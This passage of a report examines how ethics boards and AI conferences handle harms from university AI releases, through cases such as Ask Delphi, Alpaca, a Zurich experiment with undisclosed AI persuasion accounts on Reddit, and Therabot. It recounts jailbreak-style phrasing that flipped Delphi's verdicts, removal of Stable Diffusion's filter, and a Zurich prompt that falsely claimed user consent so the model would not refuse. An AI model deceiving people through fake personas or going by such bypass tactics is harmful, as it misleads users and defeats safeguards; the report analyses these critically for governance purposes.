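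AI systems can harm bystanders who never use them. A language model can produce plausible but false statements about a named person. In 2023 ChatGPT generated a false claim that the law professor Jonathan Turley had been accused of sexually harassing a student on a trip to Alaska, citing a Washington Post article that did not exist. Turley had not asked it anything. Impersonation can also hurt bystanders. In 2024 Drew Crecente discovered that someone had used Character.AI to make a chatbot with the name and photograph of his daughter, who had been murdered in 2006. The Common Rule covers only living people, so she could not have been a human subject, and her father had no connection with the chatbot until he found it.

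Both cases involved companies, but a university demo could cause the same kind of harm. SACHRP's closest example is a study with wearable sensors that happen to record passers-by. SACHRP wanted researchers to reduce the risk if a recording could damage someone's job or reputation. Because this kind of harm is direct, a willing board could address it without much difficulty, for example by asking a lab to block claims about private individuals.

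Group harm affects members of a group whether or not they took part in the research. In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford reported that software could distinguish gay from heterosexual men in 81% of cases from a single photograph of each face. They had trained it on pictures from a dating site and presented the result as a warning about privacy. Perhaps the person with the most to lose is a gay man who never used the site, but whose government punishes homosexuality and builds its own version of the software. The US Common Rule tells ethics boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of "applying knowledge gained in the research", which excludes this harm from their review.

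The usual way of describing group harm makes it easier to exclude. *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* traces concern for non-participants back to the Belmont Report, but notes that most formal policies attribute group harm to the misuse and misinterpretation of findings. A board could easily regard such misuse as a long-range effect and leave it out. According to *Ethics review of big data research*, studies that use only anonymised data can fall outside a committee's remit altogether, even though removing names does nothing to protect a group. Leaving out group harm is a large omission for AI in particular, since Bernstein and colleagues reported that harm to minority groups was among the issues Stanford's separate review panel raised most often.

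Misuse can occur when a system works exactly as its makers intended. A lab might build a voice-cloning tool for people losing their speech to motor neurone disease, and test it on patients who are delighted with it. A fraudster could use the same tool to telephone a woman in her grandson's voice and ask for money. The board would have good evidence about the patients but no duty to ask about harm to the grandmother. A test of causal proximity would not cover her harm either, because SACHRP treated a harm as remote if it depends on a chain of events, even a foreseeable one. Anyone who has heard of telephone scams could predict this harm, but it depends on a stranger deciding to commit fraud.

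When researchers release a model's weights, other people can modify it, so the model that hurts someone may not be the one the board assessed. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that grew out of research at LMU Munich, became available for download in August 2022. The accompanying code included a filter for sexual images, which users could disable with a small edit. People also trained their own versions on photographs of particular women to make fake nudes of them. A review of the original model with its filter on would have revealed little about these versions. A board could have asked how easily someone could remove the filter, but the Common Rule's criteria give it no reason to ask unless the answer affects the study's subjects.

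Other harms show up only at scale. Suppose a health chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000. Even a careful trial, with 200 participants who have ten conversations each, has about an 82% chance of producing no dangerous answers. If the public then has 50,000 conversations a day with the chatbot, about five people a day will get one. A small study may also miss effects that depend on how many people use a system. One job applicant may benefit from writing a letter with a lab's assistant, but if most applicants use it, employers will get nearly identical letters and may stop reading them.

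### Why consent can't repair group harm

Ethics boards rely heavily on telling participants about a study's risks and letting them refuse. Chapman, Quinn and Natri (2025), in *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research*, want researchers to also tell participants about possible group harm. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, reply that participants cannot reasonably opt out of group harm. Levi helped set up Stanford's separate review process and so has a stake in the debate over IRBs, but this argument doesn't depend on whether Stanford's process works.

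Suppose a lab wants to predict from people's writing whether they grew up speaking a certain minority language. It asks 1,000 speakers for their old emails, and 300 agree. The lab trains a model on those emails and publishes it, and a landlord uses it to screen applicants. The model will probably work on the 700 who refused and on speakers the lab never asked, because models are trained to learn patterns that hold beyond the training data. Refusing kept the 700 people's emails private but did not protect them from the landlord's screening. Information scientists call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who agree determine what can be inferred about everyone else.

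Refusing to contribute data can also cause harm. If hardly anyone with a particular accent contributes recordings to a speech recogniser, it will probably make more mistakes with that accent, including for people who would gladly have contributed.

Asking the group for permission may work for a tribe with an elected council, but most groups have nobody who can give permission on their behalf. Researchers can also create groups through their analysis, as Waeiss and colleagues point out. A model might find that people who send short messages after midnight are more likely to be depressed, and those people would not know that they belong to a group.

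Disclosure is still useful because people who can't escape a harm may not want to contribute to it, and they can make that choice only if the researchers mention it. That is a good reason to adopt the disclosure that Chapman and colleagues propose, but disclosure doesn't help people who never see the consent form.

### Approval comes before the release

An ethics board approves a plan before the team has collected any data. *Beyond Research Ethics* points out that board members have to rely on partial knowledge, and that their review leaves out consequences nobody knows about yet. The same is true of drug trials, but a pill's ingredients stay the same after the trial, whereas a hosted chatbot's behavior may change from one month to the next.

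For example, a board might approve a study of a homework chatbot in March. The team runs the study that autumn, finishes collecting data in December, and puts the chatbot online with its paper the following May. In August, the company that supplies the underlying model retires it, so the chatbot switches to a newer one that the team has never tested with children. By then, the doctoral student who maintained the chatbot has graduated.

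An ethics board keeps some powers after approving a study, but they are of little use once the study is over. Researchers need permission to change an approved study, but this doesn't help when the study has already ended. The Code of Federal Regulations doesn't normally require continuing review once only data analysis remains, which is often about when the public gets access. A board may suspend approval after unexpected serious harm, but the regulation refers to harm "to subjects", and withdrawing approval from a finished study doesn't take the system offline.

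*Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review* reports proposals for IRBs to audit every phase of a project, from planning to the dissemination of results. Many AI projects only begin their release at dissemination, so even that audit could end before most users start using the system.

### Countries without the clause

Rothstein and colleagues asked experts on medical research ethics from 22 countries whether ethics committees there may consider a study's effects on society, such as its consequences for public health or fair access to treatment. They also asked whether committees may consider a study's long-term implications. On both questions, the United States was the only country with a ban.

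| May committees consider... | Required | Permitted | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| effects on society? | 8 countries | 13 countries | 1 (US) |
| long-term implications? | 3 countries | 18 countries | 1 (US) |

Canada, China and the United Kingdom are among the eight countries that require ethics committees to consider effects on society. Argentina lists long-term implications as a risk that committees must consider, and Mexico includes delayed consequences.

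The contrast is somewhat smaller than it appears from these figures. For ten of the 13 countries that permit committees to consider effects on society, Rothstein and colleagues inferred the permission from broad wording and the absence of a ban. On SACHRP's reading, American boards may also consider direct harm to bystanders and groups, so the difference is whether boards may consider more distant effects.

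Committees with the power to consider effects on society don't always use it. Committees in Israel, the Netherlands and Qatar commonly consider these effects, according to the survey, while those in France usually don't. For most countries, nobody knows how often committees do so, how rigorously, or whether it changes the research. In Australia, *Empowering human research ethics committees to review genomics applications* quotes a genomics expert who expects researchers to plan for group harms and include the plan in their ethics application. She mentions that Australian applications must give particular attention to Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander concerns. This suggests that committees may take group harm more seriously when national policy names the groups, as Australia's does for Indigenous peoples.

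None of this evidence is about AI, and the survey covered only biomedical research. A computer science department that releases a chatbot may not have to consult the kind of committee surveyed. There is a hint that in Britain the power alone has not been enough. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) describes a long report, published in December 2022 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, that recommended ways to help ethics committees anticipate the effects of AI research on society. Committees would probably not have needed this advice if they were already doing this well. The 2024 paper, which looks at computing research more generally, found no well-established process for dealing with downstream harms.

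China has gone further than most countries by including AI in its ethics rules. Since December 2023, universities and companies doing ethically sensitive AI research have had to set up review committees, and systems that could sway public opinion need a second review by outside experts. As written, the rules cover several harms that an American board may pass over. But Chinese committees don't routinely publish their decisions, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the rules have led any committee to delay or change a university's release.

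## What happened when universities put AI systems in front of the public?

Most university teams publish little about how they decided to release a system, so outsiders tend to learn about the decision only if something goes wrong. Four projects left a fuller record: a website that gave moral verdicts, a low-cost imitation of ChatGPT, AI accounts that argued with people on Reddit, and a therapy chatbot that its makers tested in a clinical trial.

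### Ask Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit lab in Seattle, put online Delphi, a system it had built with the University of Washington. Visitors to the Ask Delphi website typed in a situation and got back a short moral verdict. For example, Delphi's output for "helping a friend spread fake news" was "it's bad". According to GeekWire, a technology news site, the page opened on October 14 and received 3 million unique queries within a few weeks, although the team had intended it mainly for other AI researchers.

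*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters trained on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. Some of the situations came from advice columns and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and crowdworkers supplied the judgements. The model learned to predict how those workers would judge a new situation.

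On test questions from the same collection, Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' 92.1% of the time. GeekWire reported that the figure fell to a little over 80% when the public used the system. It did not say how the team measured this, but a drop makes sense because the test questions resembled the training data, while many visitors were trying to make the system fail. If the 80% held for all 3 million queries, Delphi gave roughly 600,000 bad answers, compared with about 240,000 at the test rate.

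Some of those answers were absurd. Visitors found that Delphi's verdict on genocide changed from wrong to okay when they added "if it makes everybody happy". Jiang and colleagues list other failures in a revised version of their paper. Torturing a cat was "okay" if others didn't see it, and practising the drums was okay at 12:15 p.m. but rude at 12:30. They noticed that adding harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions could flip the verdict on a bad one. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also lists Delphi as *Incident 146* because of reports of racially biased answers.

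The team measured bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counting how often Delphi disagreed. It disagreed with 1.3% of the sentences overall and about 6% of those concerning people's economic status.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, reports that the team's ethics board exempted the annotation study from full review because the risk to annotators was minimal. The annotators were paid to rate Delphi's answers. The exemption didn't concern the public, who read the same kind of answers on the website. The paper credits four of its own authors with the advice that guided improvements to the demo, and it is unclear whether anyone outside the team reviewed the site before it opened. GeekWire later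 reported that AI2 was adjusting its review process for new public programs, so some process probably existed, but the article doesn't describe it.

Members of the public found Delphi's problems almost at once. The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan describe how the team responded in an essay for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. The team added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards it made visitors tick three boxes accepting terms before they could ask anything. It also added filters, and some of the most laughable answers disappeared between versions 1.0 and 1.0.4. Because Delphi was a hosted demo, each fix reached every visitor as soon as it went live.

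The team also kept the queries that visitors typed and used them as research data, which helped to reduce the bias that the demo had exposed. It picked 78,131 queries, about 13,000 of them relating to gender and 16,000 to race, and had crowdworkers correct Delphi's answers. A new model trained partly on those corrections disagreed with the human rights sentences about half as often, in 0.68% of cases.

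Allen and Karlan asked why Delphi's limits hadn't been obvious before launch, pointing to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft pulled within a day because of its racist and sexist tweets. The researchers conceded in a blog post that they had made mistakes and that they were surprised by how adversarial people on the internet had been. Yejin Choi, a University of Washington professor who supervised the project, was less apologetic. She told GeekWire that people interact ethically without one of them becoming an authority over the others, and she called the fear that Delphi would become one "an irrational response".

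Zeerak Talat and colleagues made a deeper objection in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), arguing that a model that generates moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. Jiang and colleagues called Delphi descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people think without prescribing what they should do. They replied that the World Values Survey has collected and published people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them.

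That comparison suits the dataset better than the website. A survey shows what share of people in a country hold a view, but Delphi's visitors saw only "it's wrong", with no percentage, no country and no sign that the crowdworkers had disagreed. An answer such as "most of our American raters would call this wrong" would have matched the team's account of Delphi much more closely, and an outside reviewer could well have suggested it.

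By 2025 the team's paper stated that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to serve as an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions. It also says that the code, models and training data are publicly available, so people can now run Delphi on their own computers without the website's disclaimers or tick boxes.

### Alpaca

On March 13, 2023, five doctoral students and three faculty members at Stanford announced a chatbot called Alpaca and opened a public demo. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues explained in *Alpaca*, the announcement on their research centre's website, that academics had no easily accessible model that came close to companies' closed models. They wanted to provide one that researchers could study.

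The team started from LLaMA, a model whose weights Meta was giving to researchers who applied for them. It used one of OpenAI's models to generate 52,000 example tasks with answers, in the style of 175 tasks that people had written. Generating the examples cost less than $500. Training LLaMA on them to produce Alpaca took three hours on eight high-end chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five students preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times, though they acknowledged the test was limited in scale and diversity.

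Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the chatbot made up facts even more often than the OpenAI model it imitated, and that it could produce toxic language and stereotypes. In one of their examples, Alpaca named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974. In another, it wrote fluent misinformation. They stated that they had "not designed adequate safety measures" and that Alpaca was therefore not ready for general use. They opened the demo to the public anyway, with three safeguards: a content filter supplied by OpenAI, a hidden statistical watermark that would probably let others recognise Alpaca's text, and terms that banned commercial use.

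Alongside the demo, the team published its training data and the code used to generate the data and train the model. It also hoped to release the weights and had asked Meta for guidance. The announcement describes no review by an ethics board or any other university office. An ethics board would probably have had no authority, since the team was studying a model rather than people. Stanford had been running its Ethics and Society Review since 2020, but that process is tied to grants.

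The team did publish its reasoning, in a section headed "Release decision". The researchers wrote that revealing the recipe would help people with bad intentions, but would also let academics study the dangers and prompt others to prepare defences. They believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. They added that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, code and weights would add little risk, because the recipe was simple enough for anyone to follow.

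The second step is fairly convincing, since $600 would not deter a determined spammer. But it depends on the first, for which the team offered only its belief about the balance. It did not estimate how many people might misuse the model or say what evidence would have changed its mind. The best support for the decision came from Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford who was not one of the authors. He said in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) that somebody was going to be first to do this with LLaMA. If so, holding Alpaca back would have delayed such a model by weeks at most.

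The team closed the demo on March 21, eight days after the announcement, although The Stanford Daily described it as less than a week. In a note added to the announcement, the researchers cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and said they had mostly achieved their goal of making the research accessible. Gizmodo headlined its article *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to 'Hallucinations' and Rising Costs*, but the team's note doesn't mention hallucinations, and Gizmodo acknowledged in the article that nobody had explained exactly what went wrong. Neither outlet described anyone hurt by the demo.

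It isn't known who noticed the filter's failings. Users may have reported them, since the team had asked them to flag bad answers, or the researchers may have found them in their own tests. The team seems to have decided on its own to withdraw the demo, and that was a sensible decision. The demo closed after eight days, which is quick compared with most university procedures.

The data and code stayed online. By April 2, more than 2,400 people had made their own copies of the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Eric Wang, a recent Stanford graduate, had published a spinoff called Alpaca-LoRA with its own live demo. The spinoff could run on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer that then cost $55. The filter and watermark were part of Stanford's demo, so people who trained their own versions didn't have to include them. Taori and colleagues had written in the original announcement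 that users could get around the safeguards by training their own models, but they hoped that setting an example would help build better norms.

The Alpaca team released a demo as well as its data and code, and the two releases carried very different risks. The team was more careful with the demo, which was easier to control. It added a filter and a watermark, and could shut the demo down at any time. It released the data and code, arguing that they added little to a recipe it had itself decided to publish.

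### The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In April 2025 the forum's moderators told its 3.8 million members about an unauthorised experiment on them, as Ho reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich had posted 1,783 comments there without disclosing that AI wrote them. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and Reddit bans misleading impersonation.

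The accounts used invented identities, including a male survivor of sexual assault, a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, a trauma counsellor, a former surrogate mother, doctors, lawyers and veterans. For some comments, a second AI model read the target's posting history and guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics so that the first model could tailor its argument. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published the second model's instructions, which falsely stated that users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. The researchers presumably added this so that the model wouldn't refuse.

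On r/changemyview, posters award a delta to a commenter who changes their view. The AI accounts collected 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers' draft paper reported success rates of 18% for tailored comments and 17% for generic ones, compared with about 3% for human commenters. But 137 deltas from 1,783 comments is just under 8%, so the higher rates must have been calculated from a smaller total. Tailoring appears to have added almost nothing, which makes the profiling of users harder to defend.

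Unlike Alpaca, this project went to an ethics committee in advance. The researchers presented it to the committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules fully. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the university said this advice was not legally binding and that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project.

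The researchers didn't follow the advice about the platform's rules, and they told participants nothing until they had finished collecting data. The moderators also complained that the team had switched to tailored arguments without going back to the committee. The researchers publicly described the work as approved by a university ethics committee, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Many readers would take that to mean a committee had examined the plan and agreed to it, which is more than the university's account supports.

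As its own safeguard, the team read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. But one of the accounts argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, so the team either checked carelessly or had a narrow idea of harm.

Forum members apparently didn't notice that they were arguing with a machine, but Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts that the researchers later disclosed, though the order of events is uncertain. The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers after data collection ended. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the two sides then argued for more than a month before the moderators went public on April 26, 2025.

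When the moderators complained and asked the university to block publication, its first response was mild. In a reply they quoted in their post, the university said it had formally warned the principal investigator, but that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project "yields important insights" and risks such as trauma were minimal. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes two researchers of online communities who disagreed. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell was more concerned about the forum, whose members might no longer trust that they were debating other people.

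Gilbert's objection concerns damage to the forum itself, which a committee can easily miss. A person who argues with a fake trauma counsellor for ten minutes may well come to no harm, so the risk to that person could fairly be called "minimal". But the damage to the forum affects millions of people, including those who never met one of the accounts, and the volunteers who had made it a place where strangers change their minds.

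The university took a stricter position within days, after Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced that the company had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The university said it would investigate and would coordinate with online communities before experiments on them, and that the committee intended to review such studies more strictly. The researchers decided not to publish and offered what they called a "full and deeply felt apology". They also stopped all use of the dataset, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

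The university later distanced itself from the project. It told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, so no Zurich researchers or students were engaged in it while it ran. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, which a university would normally give only to someone it still had some authority over, though the lead researcher and the principal investigator may have been different people. The canton's data protection commissioner was also unsure whom to investigate, and had not opened a formal inquiry when Swissinfo spoke to her. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public result from the university's investigation or Reddit's legal demands.

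The researchers mainly argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They had a point about disclosure, since people may read a comment differently if they know a machine wrote it. The moderators answered that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method is much safer, but researchers can't use it to find out whether a real poster would have changed their mind.

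The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is a better answer because it tested hidden persuasion on people who had agreed to take part in a study, without inventing a rape survivor. The hidden arguments had almost no effect. The Zurich team reported a large effect, but the results aren't comparable because r/changemyview is for people who have asked to hear the other side. Getting consent would have made the Zurich study somewhat less realistic, and the researchers might have learned less about that forum, but they could still have tested hidden persuasion.

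### Therabot

In 2019, psychiatrist Michael Heinz and clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began work at Dartmouth on Therabot, a chatbot meant to deliver mental health treatment. According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Therabot was the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial.

Unlike the other three teams, Heinz and Jacobson wanted to know whether the chatbot helped people, so their trial needed an ethics board's approval. The Delphi and Alpaca teams mainly wanted to know how well a model performed, so they could let anyone use it without first finding out how it affected users.

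Heinz also plans a narrower use for Therabot than offering it on an open website. He describes a patient who leaves a therapy session with an exercise, such as facing something they fear, and the chatbot guides them through it. In August 2026, seven years after the work began, VTDigger still described him as testing whether a machine can do therapy.

Few computer science labs could work that slowly. The Stanford team built Alpaca in less than two months, and a doctoral student who spent seven years on one chatbot would graduate with an obsolete model. Requiring a clinical trial is reasonable for software that treats depression but excessive for most research demos.

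### Which existing check could have caught each problem?

These cases are on record because they attracted attention, three for trouble and one for a successful trial. A demo that 200 people used without incident does not make the news, so the cases show how a release can fail but not how often that happens. They still make it possible to match each problem with the office or process best placed to catch it.

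| Release | Problem | Closest existing check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Delphi | Offensive verdicts that looked like moral advice | AI2's review of public programs | Unclear before launch; AI2 adjusted the process afterwards |
| Alpaca's demo | A weak content filter | The team's own testing | The team closed the demo after eight days |
| Alpaca's data and code | Others could build versions without safeguards | The team's release decision | The team foresaw the problem and accepted it |
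| Zurich's Reddit accounts | Deception, profiling and broken forum rules | The faculty ethics committee | The committee advised, and the researchers ignored at least part of the advice |
| Therabot | None reported | Ethics review of the trial | The team ran a trial and published the results |

Delphi's problems were probably the easiest to catch. Visitors found the phrases that broke it within days, so a few dozen outsiders told to be nasty could have found many of them in an afternoon. No ethics board had a clear duty to ask for that test. If the team had planned from the start to train on visitors' queries, it would have had a reason to take the website to its board. But the board would mostly have asked about privacy and consent, so it could easily have approved a site that handled visitors' data properly and still told them that genocide was okay.

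Alpaca would have interested the university's lawyers because Meta's licence barred commercial use and OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to build competitors. The team had noticed both restrictions and applied the ban on commercial use to its own users. Only the team was responsible for checking whether the filter worked. An outside reviewer might have asked for a stronger filter, but would have had more effect by asking whether to publish the training data with the demo or a few weeks later, once the team had seen how people used the demo.

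The existing check partly worked in Zurich. The committee identified two of the main problems, secrecy and the forum's rules, about six months before the first comment appeared. A committee with the power to refuse, which many American boards have, could have withheld approval until the researchers had the moderators' permission. But the university says the lead researcher had left before the study began, and a refusal might not have bound someone who no longer worked there. The committee also needed a way to learn that the plan had changed. A data protection office could have objected separately to the profiling, which was a problem whether or not the comments persuaded anyone.

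Reddit's moderators could have stopped the experiment more easily than any of these offices. They had helped researchers before and told Retraction Watch they were happy to, especially when researchers approached them first. The Zurich team didn't ask them, apparently because it expected them to refuse.

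## What do AI conferences ask about releases, and does it change anything?

AI researchers publish much of their important work at conferences rather than in journals, so a researcher who never contacts a university office about an AI system usually still has to satisfy a conference. Three of the largest, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each receive thousands of submissions a year, and a doctoral student who wants a career in AI research badly needs papers at them. Since 2020 these conferences have increasingly asked authors about the harm their work might do. They can reject a paper, but they have no authority over the website, weights or agent it describes.

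### From impact statements to a code

In 2020 NeurIPS required papers to include a broader impact statement, a short discussion of how the work might affect society, and set up ethics reviews for papers that raised concerns. The following year the programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, replaced the separate statement with a list of questions, most of which asked whether the paper described something, such as its limitations. They wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors had wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more flexibility in how they discussed it.

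Authors could answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection, and the chairs told reviewers to reward openness about possible harms. This is sensible, since authors who expect to be punished for mentioning a danger will leave it out. But it also lets authors who have done nothing about a danger say so and still get their paper published.

A smaller change, to the page limit rules, may also have mattered. The 2020 statement didn't count towards the limit, but from 2021 any discussion of harm did. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra page for societal impact, but authors could use it for another experiment instead, which would probably do more for their chances of acceptance.

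The checklist had questions about what authors had written but no rules for their conduct. NeurIPS circulated a provisional code of ethics in 2022 and adopted a final one in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024).

### What NeurIPS asks about a release

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics has four provisions that bear directly on releases:

- High-risk models: authors should release a model that people could easily misuse with "necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use", for example by making users accept a code of conduct before they get access.
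- Licences: anyone releasing data or a model should attach a licence that states its intended use and limitations.
- Documentation: authors should describe the data or model using a structured template. One common template is the model card, a short document explaining what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it does badly.
- Systems that interact with people: authors should follow their institution's procedures, such as IRB review. If the institution has none, they can arrange something informal, such as a review by colleagues.

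The code also covers harms that an American ethics board can pass over. It asks researchers to say whether their work could help someone commit fraud or impersonate public figures, and to consider foreseeable misuse that could injure people. A lab with a voice-cloning tool would therefore have to think about telephone fraud. But most of the code asks researchers to "consider" or "communicate" a risk. One of its few outright prohibitions is on research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

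The provision on direct interaction "between a technical system and human participants" seems to cover public chatbots, but it defers to the procedures of the authors' own university. If the ethics board decides that the project is about an algorithm rather than people, the authors have complied with the code. The code also doesn't define whether someone who comes across an open demo is a "participant".

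Authors deal with the code mainly through the checklist. The checklist in the NeurIPS (2026) paper template has 16 questions, each of which authors answer with yes, no or not applicable and a sentence or two of explanation. NeurIPS rejects papers without the checklist before reading them. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. NeurIPS suggests usage rules, access restrictions or safety filters. It acknowledges that effective safeguards are hard to provide and asks authors for "a best faith effort".

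Alpaca's Stanford team could have answered yes to this question, since its announcement described the demo's safeguards. The content filter proved inadequate, but the checklist doesn't require authors to say whether their safeguards work. The question also doesn't mention hosted demos or agents, although an author could reasonably treat a demo as a way of releasing a model.

Another question is about positive and negative effects on society. Under the guidance, authors should consider harms that could arise when the system works as intended, when it gives wrong results, and when people misuse it. Work that is several steps from any application is exempt, so someone with a generic method for training neural networks faster needn't discuss deepfakes, but someone who improves an image generator should.

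The same checklist also encourages authors to release their work. NeurIPS expects every paper to give other researchers some reasonable way to check its results, and for a new model this means either access to the model or a way to reproduce it. A hosted model can be enough without published weights, and for a closed model NeurIPS accepts access limited to registered users. But posting everything is the easiest way to satisfy a reviewer who cares about reproducibility, and such reviewers are probably more common than those who ask about misuse.

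### What other venues ask

ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main conferences on language technology, comes closest to a rule about deployment. Its checklist is largely based on the one NeurIPS introduced in 2021, but it adds that nobody should deploy derivatives of data obtained for research as anything other than "a research prototype", especially commercially. It also asks authors to state the intended use of whatever they release and explain how they have tried to limit it to safe circumstances. The rule would let a university put a chatbot trained on research-only data online as a prototype. But the checklist doesn't say when a system stops being a prototype, so it's unclear whether a site like Ask Delphi, which received 3 million queries, would still count as one.

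The checklist also says that ethics board approval doesn't excuse authors from discussing the work's effects on society. Authors may answer no to a question if they justify the answer, but those who systematically fail to give justifications or point to the relevant parts of the paper face rejection without review.

Two examples in ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* show how the association wants reviewers to treat releases. In one, a system would identify people as LGBTQIA, sometimes wrongly. The recommended review concludes that the researchers can't avoid the harm, and that the best they can do is promise not to release the model, data or code. In the other, which the document presents as a review to avoid, a reviewer demands that researchers withdraw a model with 60% accuracy from their country's education system or always keep a human in the loop. The document comments that 60%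 may be the best anyone can do, and that the researchers should perhaps discuss how they will make up for the model's weaknesses.

That comment is fair about accuracy but lenient toward people who have already put the model into schools. It fits the document's recommendation elsewhere that ethics chairs consider only how the authors did the research in the paper. But the document also lists harm from future applications among the issues a reviewer may raise, so a reviewer could use it to justify either a narrow or a broad approach.

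ICML (2024) based its paper guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist and asked authors whether they had discussed negative effects on society, such as disinformation. ICML's research ethics policy also makes authors responsible for complying with the EU's AI Act where it applies. The ICLR Code of Ethics is looser. It offers general principles that "should not be seen as prescriptive", so it would be hard to show that a particular release broke it. It also covers organisations that fund or host research, which would include universities. For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires authors to state how they used AI but only recommends an ethics statement.

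Computer security researchers have had longer than AI researchers to think about publishing dangerous work. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) quotes the rules for USENIX Security 2025, a leading security conference. Every submission needed a section on ethics, and authors had to address harm that might occur during the research, soon after publication or later, including effects on systems already in use. The conference could reject a paper that failed to do this, however good its science was. It also told authors that IRB approval was not enough, because IRBs can't be expected to understand security research well.

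USENIX Security expected authors to tell the affected company about a vulnerability as soon as they found it, unless they had strong reasons to wait. IEEE S&P, the conference that had accepted the Linux patches paper, suggested giving companies 45 to 90 days' notice before publication. AI conferences have no comparable waiting period for releases. The security rule works because a company can usually fix the problem while the researchers wait. When a university lab releases its own chatbot, the lab itself would have to fix any problems, and a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to test the system.

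Even USENIX Security expected authors to share their code and data openly by default and to justify in detail anything they held back. A team that wanted to withhold a dangerous tool would therefore have had to explain why.

### How ethics review works at NeurIPS

Under the 2026 NeurIPS rules, a paper goes through ethics review only if someone asks for it. The steps below come mainly from the conference's main track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) and its call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026).

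1. The ordinary reviewers, who are mostly there to judge the science, read the paper and its checklist. Any of them can flag a possible violation of the Code of Ethics. So can the area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers.
2. The conference sends the flagged paper to ethics reviewers, volunteers who take up to five papers each. In 2026 they had from July 6 to July 20, and an emergency period for late requests ran until August 13.
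3. The ethics reviewers comment on the risks and recommend ways to reduce them. The 2024 guidelines asked them to decide whether the flagged concern was valid, look for others, and judge whether the authors had done enough. A paper didn't have to resolve the risk completely.
4. The authors see the comments without the reviewers' names and can reply. They can't submit a revised paper at this stage.
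5. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair take the comments into account when they discuss the paper. The area chair then works out a decision with a senior area chair, and the programme chairs, who run the whole process, settle the difficult cases.

Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the programme chairs can do so on ethical grounds, whatever the paper's scientific quality. NeurIPS says this is rare and that the process isn't meant to punish anyone. When it has happened, the conference has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit the paper.

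NeurIPS also reserves the right to investigate after publication, withdraw a paper's published status, bar authors from future conferences and inform their institutions. Informing institutions could be useful, because a university might otherwise never hear about a bad release. However, the handbook refers to "colluding parties", wording apparently copied from the rule against reviewers who trade favours, so it isn't clear how seriously NeurIPS has considered reporting an irresponsible release.

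Outsiders see little of the ethics review process. NeurIPS publishes the ordinary reviews of every accepted paper, but it publishes the ethics reviews only if the authors agree. Without that consent, a university would have to ask its researchers what an ethics reviewer thought of their chatbot.

### Do reviewers flag the right papers?

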